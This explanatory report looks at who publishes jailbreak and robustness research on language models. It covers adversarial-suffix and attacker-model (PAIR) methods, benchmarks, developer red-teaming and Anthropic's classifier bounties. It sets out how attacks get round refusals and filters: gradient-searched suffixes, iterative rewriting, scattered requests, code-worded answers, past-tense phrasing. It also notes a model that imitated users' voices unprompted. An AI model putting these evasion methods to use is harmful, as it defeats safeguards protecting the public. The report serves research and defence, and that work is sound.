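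Jailbreak papers are also hard to identify in the results because they could go in either of two of the study's eight categories. One combines adversarial attacks with privacy, misuse in surveillance and the theft of a model's parameters. The other, on testing and evaluation, covers robustness to small changes as well as ordinary performance tests.

Across all the generative AI research in the study, companies had 30% of the papers but 60% of the citations on a fractional count. Their papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. For safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities.

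Citations show how much attention a paper gets, not how much research its authors did. Other researchers often cite a company's paper because they use the model or training method it describes, and a few such papers can make up most of a company's total. OpenAI had 17,709 citations in the dataset, but about 13,000 citations to a single OpenAI paper were missing. Including them would have raised the company's total by almost three-quarters.

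Companies' higher citation rates are evidence that they influence what other people study more than their number of papers would suggest. In ETO's data on adversarial machine learning, Microsoft's articles average 83.5 citations each, compared with 57.2 for Tsinghua and 38.1 for the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Companies have a much stronger claim to doing the most research if it is measured by how much other people use it than if it is measured by the number of papers.

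### What do the developers publish about robustness?

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) show how much of the safety research published by the frontier developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI is about robustness. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that could help developers build AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm, and put each in the category that fitted it best. They included a paper if it was on a company's website or if its first author listed one of the companies as an employer.

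| Category | What the research tries to do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's preferences, even where people struggle to judge the answers | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Explain a model's reasoning from its parameters | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Improve a model's worst behaviour on unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Find out whether a model has dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% |
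| Power-seeking tendencies | Detect and prevent attempts to gain power | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove a model's ability to do certain dangerous tasks | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create simple examples of deception and similar behaviour to study | 1 | 1% |
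| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a model can do even if it has the wrong goals | 0 | 0% |

Robustness accounts for 13% of these papers, while robustness and red-teaming together account for 25% of the conference papers in the tracker's data. Delaney's group had no category for red-teaming and may have put some of it under safety evaluations. Adding all nine safety evaluation papers to the ten on robustness would give 24%, almost the same as in the tracker's data. The periods also differ, and the tracker's figures include the developers' own conference papers. The two shares therefore don't establish that developers publish only half as much on these problems, relative to their other safety work, as everyone else does.

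Delaney and colleagues probably missed some papers too. They read the companies' websites by hand, but they found preprints by searching titles for particular safety terms. They could have missed a jailbreak paper whose title had none of those terms, unless the company also listed it on its website. An earlier version left out relevant papers because of an error in their code, which they corrected in September 2024.

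Developers may also leave their robustness research unpublished. Delaney and colleagues warn that some of it is safer to keep private, because attackers may find a defence easier to defeat if they know how it works. By contrast, they think companies can publish interpretability research with few problems. Ten papers could therefore mean that the developers did little robustness research, or that they did a lot and kept most of it private.

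Companies also have commercial reasons to keep research private. Safety research can make a model more useful, and publishing it would help competitors. Writing a paper also takes time that staff could spend on other work. To allow for unpublished work, Delaney's group considered whether reputation, regulation and usefulness gave companies a reason to work on each problem. They concluded that companies had published little on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, and would probably continue to neglect them. Robustness wasn't one of these areas, so the group didn't treat the modest number of papers on robustness as a sign that companies lacked interest in it.

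Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest this may be because the company chose to share less with competitors, because it moved from pure research towards its Gemini products, or both. Several universities also published less in 2024, so company secrecy can't explain all of the fall.

Some attacks first appear outside research papers. Maple and colleagues, for example, took the attacks in their benchmark from practitioners' reports and community submissions as well as academic research. A count of papers leaves out people who find a jailbreak and post it online, though it may include a researcher who later tests it and publishes the results.

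### An estimate for jailbreak papers

The figures for safety datasets and AI preprints give a rough estimate of how many jailbreak papers universities and nonprofits lead. They must lead nearly all the papers with no company authors, except any led by government institutes, which these counts don't separate out. Their share is therefore at least 48% if jailbreak papers resemble the safety datasets, or at least 64% if they resemble AI preprints. If they also led every paper written jointly with companies, their shares would be 79% and 91%.

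Universities and nonprofits probably lead more than half of the joint papers, but not all of them. Google DeepMind led 39% of the safety papers on which it had an author. Some of those presumably had no outside authors, in which case its share of the joint papers alone is lower. If universities and nonprofits lead the other 61% of joint papers, their overall share would be 67% on the dataset figures and 80% on the preprint figures.

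| | If jailbreak papers resemble safety datasets | If they resemble AI preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Led by universities or nonprofits, lowest possible | 48% | 64% |
| Led by universities or nonprofits, best guess | 67% | 80% |
| Led by universities or nonprofits, highest possible | 79% | 91% |
| At least one company author | 52% | 36% |

Either column could be closer for jailbreak research, and the evidence is too weak to choose between 67% and 80%. Jailbreak research is part of safety research, and companies have a direct interest in whether people can break their products, which favours the dataset figures. On the other hand, universities don't need a company's help, because they can test attacks through an ordinary account or on an open-weight model. ETO's data also don't show that large companies are especially prominent in adversarial research.

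The estimate for the frontier developers is a little firmer, because two separate counts give similar results. In the tracker's data, about 10% of the safety papers have an author from one of these developers. In the dataset review, Anthropic contributed to nine of the 144 datasets and Google to six. OpenAI contributed to four at most, because it wasn't among the five most active companies and the fifth had four datasets. The three developers therefore contributed to at most 19 datasets, or 13%. Both counts cover safety as a whole, so the developers' share of jailbreak papers could be a few points higher or lower.

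If these figures are roughly right, most of the company authors on jailbreak papers don't work for Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. They work for other technology companies, such as Microsoft, Meta and Alibaba, or for smaller firms. Most of them would be outside researchers, like academics, when they study Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT. A high company share of the papers therefore wouldn't mean that the models' developers had done most of the published work on breaking them.

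## How could universities attack models they did not build?

In 2023, two papers led by university researchers described automated ways to attack chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude. In one, researchers developed an attack on an open-weight model, where they had access to the gradients, and then tried it on a closed model. In the other, they sent a request through a model's public interface and had a second language model keep rewriting it until the target model answered. Both methods were cheap enough for a university laboratory.

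### Practising on open models

The best-known attack developed on open models comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program adds a string of text, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request. It searches for the suffix that makes the model most likely to begin its reply by agreeing to help. If x is the request plus the suffix, the program tries to minimise

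L(x) = −log p(compliant opening | x)

where p is the probability that the model gives to an opening that accepts the request. L falls as p rises. The researchers aimed only at the opening because a model that has started to comply usually carries on. A harmful request also has many possible answers, and a suffix that produced one exact answer would be useless for any other request.

The search needs gradients because there are too many possible suffixes to test them all. A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Testing every replacement for even one token would mean running the model tens of thousands of times. The gradient gives a rough estimate of which replacements would lower L, so the program can test a few promising ones. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so outsiders have to run this search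 on an open-weight model.

To make the suffix universal, Zou's group searched for one that worked on 25 harmful requests at once, then tested it on 100 new ones. With Llama-2, it worked on 84% of the new requests, compared with 35% for the best earlier method. With Vicuna, an easier open-weight target, both methods worked on 98%.

The researchers found their suffixes using only Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open-weight chat models. They also tried the suffixes on closed models, because adversarial images often fool networks other than the one they were made for. The table gives the attack success rates over 388 requests.

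| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request with no suffix | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One suffix, found on both families | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| At least one of several suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row is higher partly because the attacker gets several tries. The result for Google's PaLM 2 isn't directly comparable with the others, because the researchers checked eight of its answers each time and counted a success if any of them complied. GPT-3.5 may have been the easiest target because Vicuna's developers had trained their model on ChatGPT's answers, which would make the two models unusually similar.

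Success on an open model only roughly predicted success on a closed one. As the search went on, the suffixes kept improving or held steady on the open models but eventually became less effective on the closed ones.

Universities did only part of this research. Two of the six authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the others worked at Carnegie Mellon, the Center for AI Safety (a US nonprofit) and Bosch. On a fractional count, universities and Google DeepMind each get a third of the paper, the nonprofit a quarter and Bosch a twelfth. The group showed its results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication and expected the published examples to stop working.

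In 2024, Chao and colleagues found in JailbreakBench that the suffix attack did much worse on a later version of GPT-4, with suffixes developed on Vicuna working on only 4% of requests. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) say in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that some developers had updated their models to resist these attacks by then. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the developers had trained the models better or just added a filter.

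But better defences probably don't explain the whole drop. On Llama-2, the success rate of suffixes found separately for each request also fell, from 56% in the original paper to 3% in JailbreakBench. Llama-2 is downloadable, so no developer could have added a hidden filter between the two tests. The JailbreakBench team thinks the rates fell mainly because the requests were harder and the judge was stricter, which would have lowered the figure for GPT-4 too.

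### Using one model to attack another

The second method needs only black-box access to the target model, not its gradients. In October 2023, Chao, Robey and colleagues presented this attack, called PAIR, in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. All six authors were at the University of Pennsylvania. One language model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the first model receives the result and writes a new prompt. A developer's terms of service may still forbid using PAIR.

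PAIR worked on 73% of requests to Gemini Pro, 51% to GPT-3.5 and 48% to GPT-4. Successful attacks on these models took an average of 24 to 33 queries, more than the twenty in the paper's title. These averages exclude failed requests, which could use up to 90 queries each. PAIR rarely worked on Llama-2 (4%) or Claude Instant (3%), and never on Claude 2. The researchers attributed this to those models' extensive safety training.

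With Vicuna as the target, PAIR took about 34 seconds and three cents per jailbreak and didn't need a graphics processor. The suffix search took 1.8 hours on a specialised processor and about 256,000 queries. This comparison somewhat overstates PAIR's advantage, because the suffix search sends its queries to the researchers' own copy of a model. Once they have a universal suffix, trying it on a closed model takes only one query per request. PAIR's main advantage is that it can adapt its prompts to the closed model itself.

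Even PAIR benefited from open weights. The researchers mostly used Mixtral, an open-weight model, to write the attack prompts, which succeeded on 88% of requests to Vicuna. When GPT-3.5 wrote the prompts, the rate was 69%. The researchers suspect GPT-3.5's safety training made it a worse attacker.

Some public interfaces also return the probabilities of possible next words. Three members of the JailbreakBench team, all at the Swiss university EPFL, had used these probabilities in an attack that combined a handwritten prompt with random changes to a suffix. It succeeded on 78% of requests to GPT-4 and 90% to Llama-2, far more than the gradient-based suffixes in the same tests. It needed about 1,000 queries per request on GPT-4, not counting the work of preparing the prompt. Attacks could therefore succeed without gradients, at least when people contributed some of the ideas.

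### Do published attacks work on newer models?

Most published attacks work less often on newer models, but a few still work very well. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 attacks on ten models, using the same requests and the same judge. The researchers work at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the University of Melbourne and Tsinghua University.

| Target model | Average success rate over the 30 attacks |
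|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight, from OpenAI) | 9.1% |

An attacker needs only one method that works, so the averages are a misleading guide to whether someone can break a model. Six of the attacks, including one closely related to PAIR, never worked on GPT-5.1, but another succeeded on 94% of requests. Half never worked on gpt-oss-120b, but one succeeded on 82%. Most of the 30 papers reported their main results on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so someone who adapted the methods to the newer models could probably do better.

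The ten models include several from 2025 but none from 2026. Fang's group also left out attacks that need gradients, so the study can't show how well suffixes from open models now transfer to closed ones. Gradient search has kept improving on open-weight models, where the AI-written algorithms in *Claudini* outperformed older ones.

Reproducing attacks has also become much faster. Fang's group had AI agents read the papers and write working versions of the attacks, which took an average of 28 minutes each. Google's Gemini planned the work, Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the code, and a version of GPT-5.1 checked it. Academics are thus using frontier developers' products to build attacks on those products. The researchers acknowledge that this could also make misuse easier.

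The reproduced success rates typically differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points. They were only 0.26 points higher on average because results up to 20 points too high largely cancelled out others up to 16 points too low. The researchers also made a second attempt only when a result was well below the published figure, which would push the average up.

In a test with five attacks, the average success rate was 66.5% when the agents had only the paper and 86.3% when they also had the original code. Written descriptions often leave out details that matter, such as how many times the program should retry.

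### Shared benchmarks

Early jailbreak papers were hard to compare because nearly every group tested its attack differently. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine ways of running the tests across ten papers. One neglected detail was the limit on the length of the model's answers, which could change the success rate by up to 30%.

HarmBench gave researchers a common set of 510 harmful requests and a judge that anyone could download. It compared 18 attack methods on 33 models, nine of them closed. Every attack did badly on at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones from the same family, so how a developer trained a model seemed to matter much more than its size.

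Universities and a nonprofit did most of this work. HarmBench's twelve authors were at the Center for AI Safety, the University of Illinois, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Microsoft. If each author gets an equal share of the credit, the Center for AI Safety accounts for half of the paper, the universities for five-twelfths and Microsoft for one-twelfth. No author listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI as an employer.

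JailbreakBench, released a few months later by researchers at Penn, ETH Zurich, EPFL and Sony AI, made it even easier to start. Researchers can run its tests on rented models, without a graphics processor of their own. It has only 100 harmful requests, 45 of them from earlier datasets. It also includes an archive of prompts from published attacks, so a new group can test a defence without first recreating those attacks. Within two months of the benchmark's release, Google's Gemini team had also used its requests to test Gemini 1.5.

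The benchmark also includes 100 harmless requests on the same topics, to identify models that look safe because they refuse too much. Llama-2, which had resisted most of the attacks, refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9%.

Companies still had some influence over what these academic benchmarks measured. The HarmBench team wrote its requests after summarising the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection, and the categories in JailbreakBench follow OpenAI's policy. Using company policies makes sense for testing whether models obey their developers' rules, but it could miss harms that no developer has thought to forbid.

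Many of the requests are also for information that is easy to find elsewhere. A HarmBench co-author searched Google for answers to a sample of 20 requests from AdvBench, the dataset Zou's group made for the suffix attack, and found answers to half of them. Researchers, including Fang's group, were still using AdvBench in 2026. A high success rate on it shows that a model's refusals are unreliable, but not that the model gives criminals much help.

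A shared set of requests doesn't guarantee comparable results either. The JailbreakBench paper and the latest version of the PAIR paper, both led by Patrick Chao, used the same 100 requests and model versions but different judges.

| Attack and target | Success rate with Llama Guard as judge (PAIR paper) | Success rate with Llama-3-70B as judge (JailbreakBench) |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Vicuna | 88% | 69% |
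| Suffix search on Vicuna | 56% | 80% |
| PAIR on GPT-3.5 | 51% | 71% |
| PAIR on GPT-4 | 48% | 34% |

PAIR looks much better than the suffix search on Vicuna in one paper and somewhat worse in the other. Some of the difference could be chance, because both attacks involve randomness. But the PAIR paper used Llama Guard both to decide when to stop searching and to score the results. If Llama Guard mistook a harmless answer for a jailbreak, the search would stop and the answer would count as a success. JailbreakBench prevents this by forbidding attacks from using its final judge during the search.

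### Who paid for the research?

Governments, charities and companies have funded university jailbreak research, sometimes supporting the same paper. JailbreakBench acknowledges support from the US Army Research Office, the US National Science Foundation, armasuisse (the Swiss defence procurement agency) and two philanthropies, the Sloan Foundation and Open Philanthropy. Three of its twelve authors had fellowships or awards from Google or Amazon.

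Neither company made any of the four models the benchmark first covered, so the researchers weren't testing their sponsors' products. Company money could still affect which problems academics choose, but the acknowledgments give no amounts, and it's hard to say how much the work depended on it.

Zou and colleagues had grants from the US military and the National Science Foundation, and computing time from the Center for AI Safety. Fang's group had Chinese public funding. Defence agencies probably support this work because a military that wants to use language models needs to find out how easily an enemy could manipulate them.

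Classifying a paper by its authors' employers can therefore give a quite different result from classifying it by its funders. In a count by sector, all of the Penn authors are academics, whether the government or Amazon funded them.

### Closed models change and open models lag

A name such as "GPT-4" can cover several versions of a closed model, and outside researchers don't always know which one they are attacking. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by trying 1,000 times to get each version of several OpenAI models to reveal a secret. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on the next, so researchers who named the model only as "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have reported either figure.

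Many papers are this vague. Evertz's group, based mostly at German universities and research institutes, checked 72 papers on language models from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. They looked for nine common flaws and found at least one in every paper. Roughly half the papers were about the security of language models themselves, and the rest used models for tasks such as finding bugs in software, so the rates below aren't specific to jailbreak research.

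| Flaw | Share of the 72 papers |
|---|---|
| Doesn't identify the model precisely enough to repeat the work | 73.6%, and a further 12.5% in part |
| Applies findings from one model to others without testing them | 47.2%, including partial and likely cases |
| Uses prompts that are too vague, or the same prompt for every model | 31.9%, including partial and likely cases |

The papers discussed only 15.7% of the flaws that the reviewers found, and none mentioned the problem with model versions. That problem is easy to fix, because researchers can usually report the version or at least the date. Applying findings to untested models is a more serious problem for universities, which often use small open-weight models to draw conclusions about large closed ones.

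Open-weight models stay available, but attack results can still depend on which copy is tested. People often run compressed copies, which store each parameter less precisely. In the same secret-keeping test, attacks on one set of Llama-2 copies succeeded 11.2% of the time without compression and 29.6% of the time with one common level of compression.

The instructions a model receives before the conversation also affect how often attacks succeed. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on models after telling each to adopt one of five personalities, such as conscientious or outgoing. This raised the success rate on Llama-2 from 2% to 58% in one case, and cut the rate on Llama-3.1 from 54% to as little as 2% in another.

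At least one personality made the attack more successful in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack tested. Chance alone would produce about the same result, because at least one of five personalities would beat the default about five times in six, or in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations. A rise of 56 percentage points is much harder to attribute to chance.

Park's group, at three Korean universities and a national research institute, published this study in August 2026 using seven models from 2023 and 2024, the largest of which has 13 billion parameters. Older models make it easier to compare results with earlier papers, but they are a poor guide to how often the same thing happens with the models most people now use.

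Schwinn and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, Mila, the University of Montreal and MIT, still think academics should concentrate on open models. They think that universities are better at producing reliable, general findings than at breaking the latest product, and that nobody yet knows how to make even a small model robust. They also think that academics, who have no product to sell, are freer than companies to look for embarrassing failures.

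They acknowledge some good objections. Research on open models may always be behind, and academics may spend their time rediscovering flaws that developers already know about. A real product may also have filters and systems that watch for suspicious users, which a researcher wouldn't see when testing a downloaded model. And people found some important weaknesses only by experimenting with real systems. For example, putting a harmful request in the past tense could get past the refusals of many leading models.

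Rediscovering a weakness that a developer's staff already know about does little to help the developer fix its model, but the result is still useful to the public and other researchers, who can't learn from something that a company has kept to itself.

Schwinn's group suggests that developers give researchers special access and promise to keep a particular version of a model available for a set period. Other groups could then repeat an experiment on a closed model and test whether a new attack is better than an old one. Researchers still wouldn't have the gradients, and they wouldn't know which filters were in place unless the developer also told them.

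## What testing do the developers run, and how much of it is published?

Developers test their closed models mainly with staff red teams, invited experts, automated attacks and bug bounties. They publish many of their methods and overall results, but few of the attacks that worked.

### Staff red teams

A developer's own staff are usually the first to attack a new model. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that internal teams set the first priorities for testing because they have seen early results and know how the company developed the model. Staff can also test things that the company won't show outsiders, for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets.

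Developers can test a helpful-only model, which they have trained to be useful but not to refuse. This gives them an idea of what an attacker could get if every safeguard failed, and lets them measure what each safeguard adds. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, ran this kind of test at Anthropic with a sample of prompts from people who had tried to jailbreak Claude.

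| Version of Claude | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only | About 16% |
| With refusal training | About 14% |
| With refusal training and a classifier on inputs | 2% |
| With refusal training and classifiers on inputs and outputs | 0.5% |

Refusal training made little difference to these prompts, but the classifiers made a large difference. An outside researcher attacking the finished product would see only the last figure. Even the helpful-only model scored low, probably because people had reworded the questions so much to get past the classifiers that the answers contained little harmful information.

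A lot of company red-teaming tests products built around a model. Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018, and in January 2025 it released a white paper about testing 100 products. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 24% of these were models, 45% were apps and features, and the rest were plugins and copilots (Microsoft's name for AI assistants). A jailbreak paper that tests a model on its own doesn't cover weaknesses in the software around it.

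### Experts invited before release

OpenAI brought in outside experts to test its image generator DALL-E 2 in early 2022. It began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 that August, according to *AI Red Teaming* (2023) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large developers set up. OpenAI later put out an open call for testers to join a standing network.

Invited experts know things that staff may not, such as the politics of a particular region or how a biology laboratory works. For example, scientists assessed how well OpenAI's o1 models could write protocols for biological experiments. Companies also hope that people will trust the results more if some testers are outsiders, although the companies still choose the testers and decide what they can see.

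In its white paper, Ahmad's group describes a choice between two kinds of access. Experts who test an early version, without its safeguards, can find out what the model is capable of, including abilities the public may never see, but the developer may change the model so much before release that their findings no longer apply. Experts who test a later version, still before release, can find out whether the safeguards work. OpenAI has given testers a product like ChatGPT, a direct connection for their own programs, or a tool that displays several answers side by side. None of these includes the model's gradients. The group accepts that deeper access could help with some other research but considers these forms of access enough for assessing the risks of releasing a model.

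The experts' findings often become permanent tests. While testing GPT-4o, for example, they found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, so OpenAI added safeguards and a test for this. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the experts' own. OpenAI can easily run these tests again on later models. System cards usually list the areas the experts tested and the experts' backgrounds, and include a few examples that influenced the company's decisions.

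Ahmad and colleagues warn that early access to a new model can also give testers an unfair advantage over competitors in their own research or business.

### Automated red-teaming

Automated red-teaming is cheaper per attack than hiring people, but it tends to repeat itself, as DeepMind's question-writing model did in 2022. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a way to reduce this repetition. A capable model first generates a varied list of things ChatGPT shouldn't do. OpenAI then trains a second model to make ChatGPT do them, rewarding it when an attack succeeds and giving it a further reward when the attack differs from its earlier ones.

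OpenAI published a paper about the method, so universities can use the same method on open-weight models. Developers still have an advantage, because they can attack models they haven't released and use a helpful-only version of their best model as the attacker. Using a helpful-only model avoids the handicap that safety training may have given GPT-3.5 in PAIR.

### How do written rules become a filter?

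Anthropic has published an unusually full account of one defence, Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a plain-English list of topics the classifiers should allow, such as high-school chemistry, and topics they should block, such as purifying restricted chemicals.

Sharma and colleagues turned the lists into classifiers in five steps:

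1. A helpful-only model wrote requests covering every category on both lists.
2. The same kind of model wrote harmful and harmless answers, and another model removed any accidental refusals.
3. Language models and other programs varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A helpful-only model read descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and wrote new attacks.
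5. The researchers trained one classifier to judge what users typed and another to judge the model's answers. They added harmless examples from contractors so that the classifiers would block fewer ordinary requests.

The main advantage is speed. If Anthropic learns of a new threat, it can change the lists and generate new training data without waiting for people to attempt the attack. Without the list of permitted topics, the classifiers would block too many harmless questions on related subjects.

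The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. After each token, it estimates the probability p that the complete answer will be harmful. Its training minimises

λ · L(next token) + the sum over all positions t of L(y, p at position t)

where y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The second term penalises wrong estimates at every point in the answer. The first keeps the classifier good at predicting text, which helps to prevent it from fitting its training examples too closely, and λ sets how much this matters. When p passes a fixed threshold, the system stops the answer.

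A university could follow most of this method with open-weight models. The paper includes Anthropic's rules on chemical weapons and the templates it used for the classifiers, but leaves out some details to protect the system. A university couldn't test the resulting classifiers on Claude, though, or find out how often they would block Claude's ordinary users.

### From the prototype to the public challenge

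Anthropic tested a prototype through a private bug bounty with HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, from the summer of 2024, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants, and 183 took an active part. They included academics and professional red-teamers.

Over two months, participants tried to find a single strategy that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half of the relevant detail in a helpful-only model's answer. Nobody got answers to all ten. Nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six questions. When Sharma's group required as much detail as a helpful-only model's answer, no report had more than five.

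The participants spent over 3,000 hours on this, by a cautious estimate. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers calculated it from usage logs and the hours participants reported, which may be too high. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per hour on the central estimate.

The result is less impressive because the prototype blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A filter that strict should stop many jailbreaks, but no company could sell a chatbot with it. One participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic discovered that a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier detected a problem. The company didn't count this as a failure of the classifier, although it would make no difference to someone using a real product which part had failed.

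Sharma's group then built a version that people could use. In a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons, 86% of attacks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They also increased computing costs by 23.7%.

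The fall from 86% to 4.4% is large, but neither figure is the chance that a typical jailbreak works. The researchers discarded prompts that failed even on a helpful-only model, which pushed up the first figure. They also set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many prompts as possible from their own jailbreak dataset, within limits on false alarms, which may have lowered the second. Although they designed some of the attacks to get around classifiers, they fixed the prompts in advance, whereas a real attacker can try something else after a failed attempt.

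From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a version of Claude with the new classifiers. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total and sent more than 300,000 messages. For five days, nobody got answers to all eight questions. Four participants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh days. One had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic considered another borderline. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the other two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

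Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally watch for repeated attempts and fix weaknesses. Both points are reasonable, but a real attacker could also spend much longer than a week. Prize money may also have affected the result, since the company offered none until the third day and the first participant to finish did so about three days later.

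### The 2026 version

Anthropic continued to pay people to attack its classifiers. In May 2025, it offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak in a private test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and later that month it moved the participants to a new programme with Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes what the company learned from further testing and the system it built in response.

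Two kinds of attack had got past the old classifiers. In one, the attacker scatters a harmful request through harmless material and has the model put it back together. In the other, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, for instance with code words, so that a classifier checking only the answer doesn't flag it. These attacks can also make the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that combined the two methods.

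The researchers' first response was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the user's request. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run, so they put a cheaper classifier in front of it to pick out the suspicious conversations. In the final version, a probe does this first check. A probe is a simple formula that estimates from the model's internal activations (the numbers it calculates while producing each token) whether a conversation is harmful. These numbers already exist, so the probe adds almost no cost. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system then combines their scores:

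final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Only the developer can build a probe for a closed model, because nobody else has access to its activations. But the method for training one is in the paper, so academics can try it on open-weight models.

People attacked four versions of the system. The team counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail an unprotected model would give.

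| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost, relative to the old design | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, updated | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

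Anthropic puts the final version's extra computing at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers. That saving is clear, but the improvement in security is less certain because the tests found so few vulnerabilities. If the final version were only as secure as the one before it, 198,000 attempts would still find one vulnerability or none about half the time. Even at the old design's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. The classifiers also protected different models in different tests, and the researchers changed some of the questions and payments along the way.

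Anthropic reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak in the final version during more than 1,700 hours of testing. That finding depends on the definition of "universal". Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions, but in their results they use the term only for jailbreaks that get answers to all eight. The one high-risk vulnerability in the final version got answers to a majority of the questions, either six or seven.

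Bounty hunters may also miss jailbreaks that other experts would find. They found no universal jailbreak in the third system in 569,000 attempts, but according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The old design also did worse than the company's short summary suggests. The summary mentions one universal jailbreak, apparently from the public challenge, while the paper reports four in its tests of the updated version. The testers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find.

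This paper's 29 authors all work at Anthropic, so any count by employer would list the whole paper under a frontier developer, even though people outside the company did much of the testing.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run a series of private bounties for universal jailbreaks that reveal dangerous biological information. The first two also covered chemistry.

| Announced or opened | What people could attack | Number of questions | Top reward |
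|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks online | 10 | $25,000 |
| 25 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5, only in the desktop app for the coding tool Codex | 5 | $25,000 |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models, plus GPT-5.5 until 27 July | Not stated | $50,000 |

Applications for the second programme opened on 25 August, according to the application page, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), although OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) is dated 5 September. Testing began on 16 September.

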